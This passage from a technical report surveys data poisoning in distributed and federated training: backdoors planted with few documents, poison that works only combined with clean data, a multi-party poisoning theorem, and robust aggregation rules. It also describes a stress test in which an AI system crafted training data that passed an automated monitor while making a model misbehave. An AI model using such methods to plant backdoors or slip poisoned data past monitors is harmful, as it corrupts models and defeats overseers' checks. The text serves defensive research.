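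| Workers | Tokens per shard | Poison in one shard if it has all 250 documents | Average number of poisoned documents per shard if they are spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 billion | 0.0016% | 25 |
| 100 | 2.6 billion | 0.016% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 260 million | 0.16% | 0.25 |

With 100 workers, a single shard could contain all the poisoned documents and still be 99.98% clean. An evaluator who read ten million tokens chosen at random from the full 260 billion would have about a 1% chance of finding any poisoned documents.

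Spreading the poisoned documents across workers makes a bad worker even harder to identify. Of 1,000 workers, 250 might each hold one poisoned document. To get down to 100 poisoned documents, the number with which the attack failed in the tests, the server would have to exclude 150 of those workers, each on the evidence of one document. Many defences assume a limit on the share of workers with poisoned data, but here the number of poisoned documents matters more than how many workers hold them.

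Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The model kept to English without the trigger and after phrases that resembled it, so an evaluator could try a phrase close to the trigger and still find nothing wrong.

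These experiments did not divide the data among workers. If workers send a gradient after every step and the server averages them, the calculation is the same as for one large batch, so the findings should carry over. The findings are a less reliable guide to federated averaging, which dilutes what a single poisoned worker has learned. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one might take more documents.

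Further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor in the language-switching tests, though the rate depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. A server's operator could therefore finish training with data from the most trusted sources, but couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone without knowing the trigger. Methods that examine a model's inner layers or search for triggers, such as *CrowdGuard* and ARGUS, don't require the trigger in advance, but their tests used far smaller models.

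### Data that do harm only in combination

A server that tests each shard separately, by training a model on it and checking how that model behaves, may miss a shard that is harmful only when combined with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned data that had little effect alone but created a backdoor once they added clean data.

One of their experiments used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The researchers then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 to see whether the network would classify them as 7.

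| Data added to the poisoned set | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Without the patch, the network trained on the 60.5% mixture called at most 0.3% of the test digits 7.

The likely explanation is that every poisoned picture has both the patch and a digit from 0 to 4, so the network can't learn from these pictures alone which feature goes with the label 7. Clean pictures of 0 to 4 show that it is the patch, because these digits have their own labels when the patch is missing. Extra pictures of other digits don't help to separate the two features.

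The effect was stronger in a language model with eight billion parameters. The poisoned data were 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt requesting a list included a certain name. A model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of the questions that contained the name and to none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

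Clarke and colleagues propose a simple formula for the share L of the unwanted behaviour that the model learns to show after the trigger:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that match it exactly. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes worked alone.

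In distributed training, all the workers are learning the same task, so the other workers' shards can supply matching clean data. A poisoned shard could therefore look harmless when tested separately and still give the merged model a backdoor.

Leaving out one party at a time could also mislead an auditor, even one who knew the trigger. Suppose one party in the digit experiment supplied the poisoned data and another supplied the clean pictures of 0 to 4. Leaving out either party would remove most of the backdoor's effect on the other digits, so the auditor would suspect both.

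The researchers trained on all the data together, not on separate workers. If the server averages gradients after every step, the poisoned and clean examples still influence each step together. In federated averaging, the poisoned worker trains for longer without seeing the clean examples, so combining the two kinds of data might not have the same effect. In the language experiments, the researchers only fine-tuned two small models, mostly with a method that changes relatively few parameters.

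The server should therefore test the merged model as well as the separate shards, although it still needs inputs that contain the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, removing or standardising features that reveal where examples came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing the data. A federated server can't edit the workers' data, so it would have to rely on them to do this.

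Reading the examples directly may not be enough either. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test in which an AI system tried to write training data that would pass an automated monitor but make a small research model misbehave. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting it practise against the monitor, which resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The result suggests that a server should limit how often outsiders can submit data and see whether it passed.

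### A limit that applies to every defence

The failures described so far involve particular checks, and better checks might replace them. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proved a limit on any procedure that learns from several parties' data, whatever defences it includes.

In their model, m parties take turns contributing examples drawn at random from their own data. An attacker chooses k of the parties before training and controls what they contribute. A number p between 0 and 1 limits how far the distribution of each corrupted party's next example may depart from the honest one. If p = 1, the attacker has full control. If p = 0.1, for instance, the party could contribute an honest example 90% of the time and one chosen by the attacker the other 10%.

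Let B be any bad outcome, such as a trained model that misclassifies a particular picture, and let μ be its probability without an attack. The theorem states that some attack can raise this probability to

$$\mu^{\,1-pk/m}$$

or as close to that value as the attacker likes, given enough computing time. If the attacker fully controls half the parties and μ is 0.01, the probability rises to 0.01 to the power ½, which is 0.1.

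A small example shows where the exponent comes from. Two workers each contribute one picture, and the model fails only if both are ambiguous. Each worker has a 10% chance of drawing an ambiguous picture, so the model fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An attacker who controls one worker can contribute an ambiguous picture every time, which raises the failure probability to the other worker's 0.1, as in the formula. The attacker's picture has its correct label, and an honest worker might have contributed the same one.

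With full control of each corrupted party, the theorem gives these probabilities for 20 parties.

| Chance of failure without an attack | One corrupted party | Four corrupted parties | Ten corrupted parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 16% | 32% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0016% | 0.1% |

The general attack extends the same idea by simulating the rest of training and choosing examples that tend to lead to B. The attacker must be able to generate data like the other parties', but doesn't need to see their actual examples. In federated learning, the attacker only needs to know how the honest updates have changed the shared model, so Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that keeping individual updates secret doesn't prevent the attack.

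The theorem therefore implies that when honest data leave some chance of failure, no defence can remove all of an attacker's influence. It also shows that judging examples one at a time can't solve the problem, because the attacker can use correctly labelled examples that an honest party might have supplied.

The theorem does not mean that every model will fail or that defences are useless. If a failure is impossible without an attack, μ is 0 and the formula gives 0. If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance without an attack, the guaranteed attack raises it to only about 16 in a million when four of 20 parties are corrupted. A defence or a better learning method that lowers μ therefore also weakens the guaranteed attack. However, the theorem gives only the damage that an attacker can always do, and attacks on particular systems may do much more.

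The theorem does not make detection impossible either. Suppose 10% of an honest worker's pictures are ambiguous, and an attacker raises this to 20%. A single picture provides almost no evidence of the attack, but 1,000 pictures would include about 200 ambiguous ones instead of 100, and chance typically changes an honest worker's count by only about ten. A server could easily notice the difference if it knew to count ambiguous pictures and knew that 10% is normal for that worker. The normal rate is hard to know if every worker's data are different.

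Exact recovery by majority vote is also consistent with the theorem. When the server supplies the shard and fixes every random choice, an honest worker can return only one result. An attacker therefore cannot choose among several equally honest results, and any result other than the honest one creates a dispute.

### Honest workers with rare data

Checks can also reject good data. Tian and colleagues measured how much a defence lowers accuracy when there are no attackers. They divided 20 workers into ten pairs, one for each class of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the most uneven arrangement, they gave each pair 90% of the photographs from its class.

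CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of ships, so one pair of workers would have about 4,500 of them. Their data would be mostly ships, so their updates would look different from everyone else's. If the server excluded both, it would lose nine-tenths of the ship pictures in the training data.

The table shows the final model's accuracy. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, and DSPO is the researchers' own method. The attackers changed every label in their data to a random wrong one.

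| Aggregation rule | Similar data, no attackers | Uneven data, no attackers | Uneven data, 8 of 20 workers poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.5% | 59.0% | 46.1% |
| Krum | 61.5% | 32.5% | 7.6% |
| Median | 68.3% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 70.7% | 59.4% | 46.0% |
| DSPO | 70.9% | 59.7% | 53.5% |

With similar data across workers, Krum was nine percentage points less accurate than plain averaging. The gap grew to more than 26 points with uneven data, because Krum uses only one worker's update per round and each worker had mostly one class of picture. Under attack, Krum's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing, probably because it selected updates from workers whose labels were all wrong.

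A server usually can't tell whether attackers are present, so it has to run its defence in every round. Tian and colleagues therefore argue that a good defence should do little harm when every worker is honest. DSPO (Detect and Suppress the Potential Outliers) gives unusual updates less weight instead of discarding them.

1. The server finds the median of each parameter across all the updates and subtracts these medians from every update.
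2. It compares the updates in pairs. If two updates differ from the medians in broadly the same direction, each gives the other a vote of +1. Otherwise, each gives the other −1.
3. It adds up each worker's votes and converts the total into confidence points. A positive total counts in full, a total slightly below zero earns one point, and a lower total earns half a point.
4. It adds these points to the worker's points from earlier rounds and weights the updates in proportion.

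Suppose 12 of the 19 other workers agree with a worker and seven disagree. Its total is 5, so it gets five points. If seven agree with another worker and 12 disagree, that worker's total is −5 and it gets half a point. If this continues, the second worker will have a tenth of the first one's weight. An honest worker with rare data can therefore remain in training but have very little influence.

DSPO had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 with eight poisoned workers, but on the easier clothing images with uneven data, the trimmed mean was slightly more accurate (83.1% against 82.7%). The experiments covered only label flipping, so DSPO's performance against backdoors is unknown.

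Keeping a worker at low weight at least lets the server correct a mistake. If enough workers hold each class, the server could also compare each worker only with others that hold similar classes, much as Zhao and colleagues choose evaluators.

### When plain averaging is safer

The proof in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that plain averaging can beat robust rules on very varied data uses three quantities:

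- δ is the share of workers with poisoned labels.
- ξ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, so it measures how varied the honest data are.
- A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average.

The paper measures error by the squared length of the honest workers' average gradient at the final model, which is zero if training has reached a point where that gradient vanishes. After enough rounds, and without constant factors, the upper bounds are

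$$\text{robust rule: }\rho^2\xi^2,\qquad \text{plain average: }\delta^2A^2$$

where ρ measures how well the robust rule approximates the honest average. No rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ) or 1, whichever is smaller. The table uses this smallest possible value and sets A to 1.

| Workers with poisoned labels | Robust rule, similar data (ξ = 0.1) | Robust rule, very varied data (ξ = 1) | Plain average |
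|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00016 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
| 40% | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

When the data varies widely, honest gradients are as far from the average as poisoned ones, so a robust rule removes useful information that plain averaging keeps.

In experiments with ten workers, one of them poisoned, plain averaging gave the most accurate models on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when each worker had only one class. Those models were still less accurate than models trained without an attack. When the data was mildly uneven across workers, some of the robust rules did as well as averaging or better. When the workers had similar data, nearly all the methods worked well.

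*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) proves that methods designed for Byzantine workers are also optimal against attackers who can only poison data. This result is compatible with the previous proof, though it seems to contradict it, because the two allow different kinds of poison and use "optimal" loosely.

The case for plain averaging depends on A having a limit. False labels alone can satisfy this condition. For softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that A can be at most

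$$2\sqrt{K}\;\max_w\lVert\bar a_w\rVert$$

where K is the number of classes and $\bar a_w$ is the average list of features in worker w's data. With ten classes and average lists no longer than 1, the limit is 6.3. The features must not be negative, which is true of ordinary pixel values.

The argument for Byzantine-robust methods applies to attackers who can replace a worker's entire dataset, including the features. If an attacker made the features 1,000 times larger, the limit on A would rise to about 6,300, and the bound for plain averaging would grow a millionfold. The bound for a robust rule would stay the same because it doesn't contain A.

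Both proofs also concern how the worst-case error grows, so two methods can be optimal in this sense and still differ by a constant factor. When only a small share of workers is poisoned, the trimmed mean and plain averaging both match the lower bound on data that varies widely. The trimmed mean's bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2δ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of workers are poisoned and 25 when 40% are.

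When the workers' data vary widely, a server can therefore reasonably use plain averaging if the workers are certain to run the correct software and their inputs are certain to stay within a normal range. Otherwise, the server can shrink every update longer than a fixed limit before averaging, which bounds A even when workers send false updates. The limit has to be loose enough for honest workers with rare data, whose updates may be longer than the rest.
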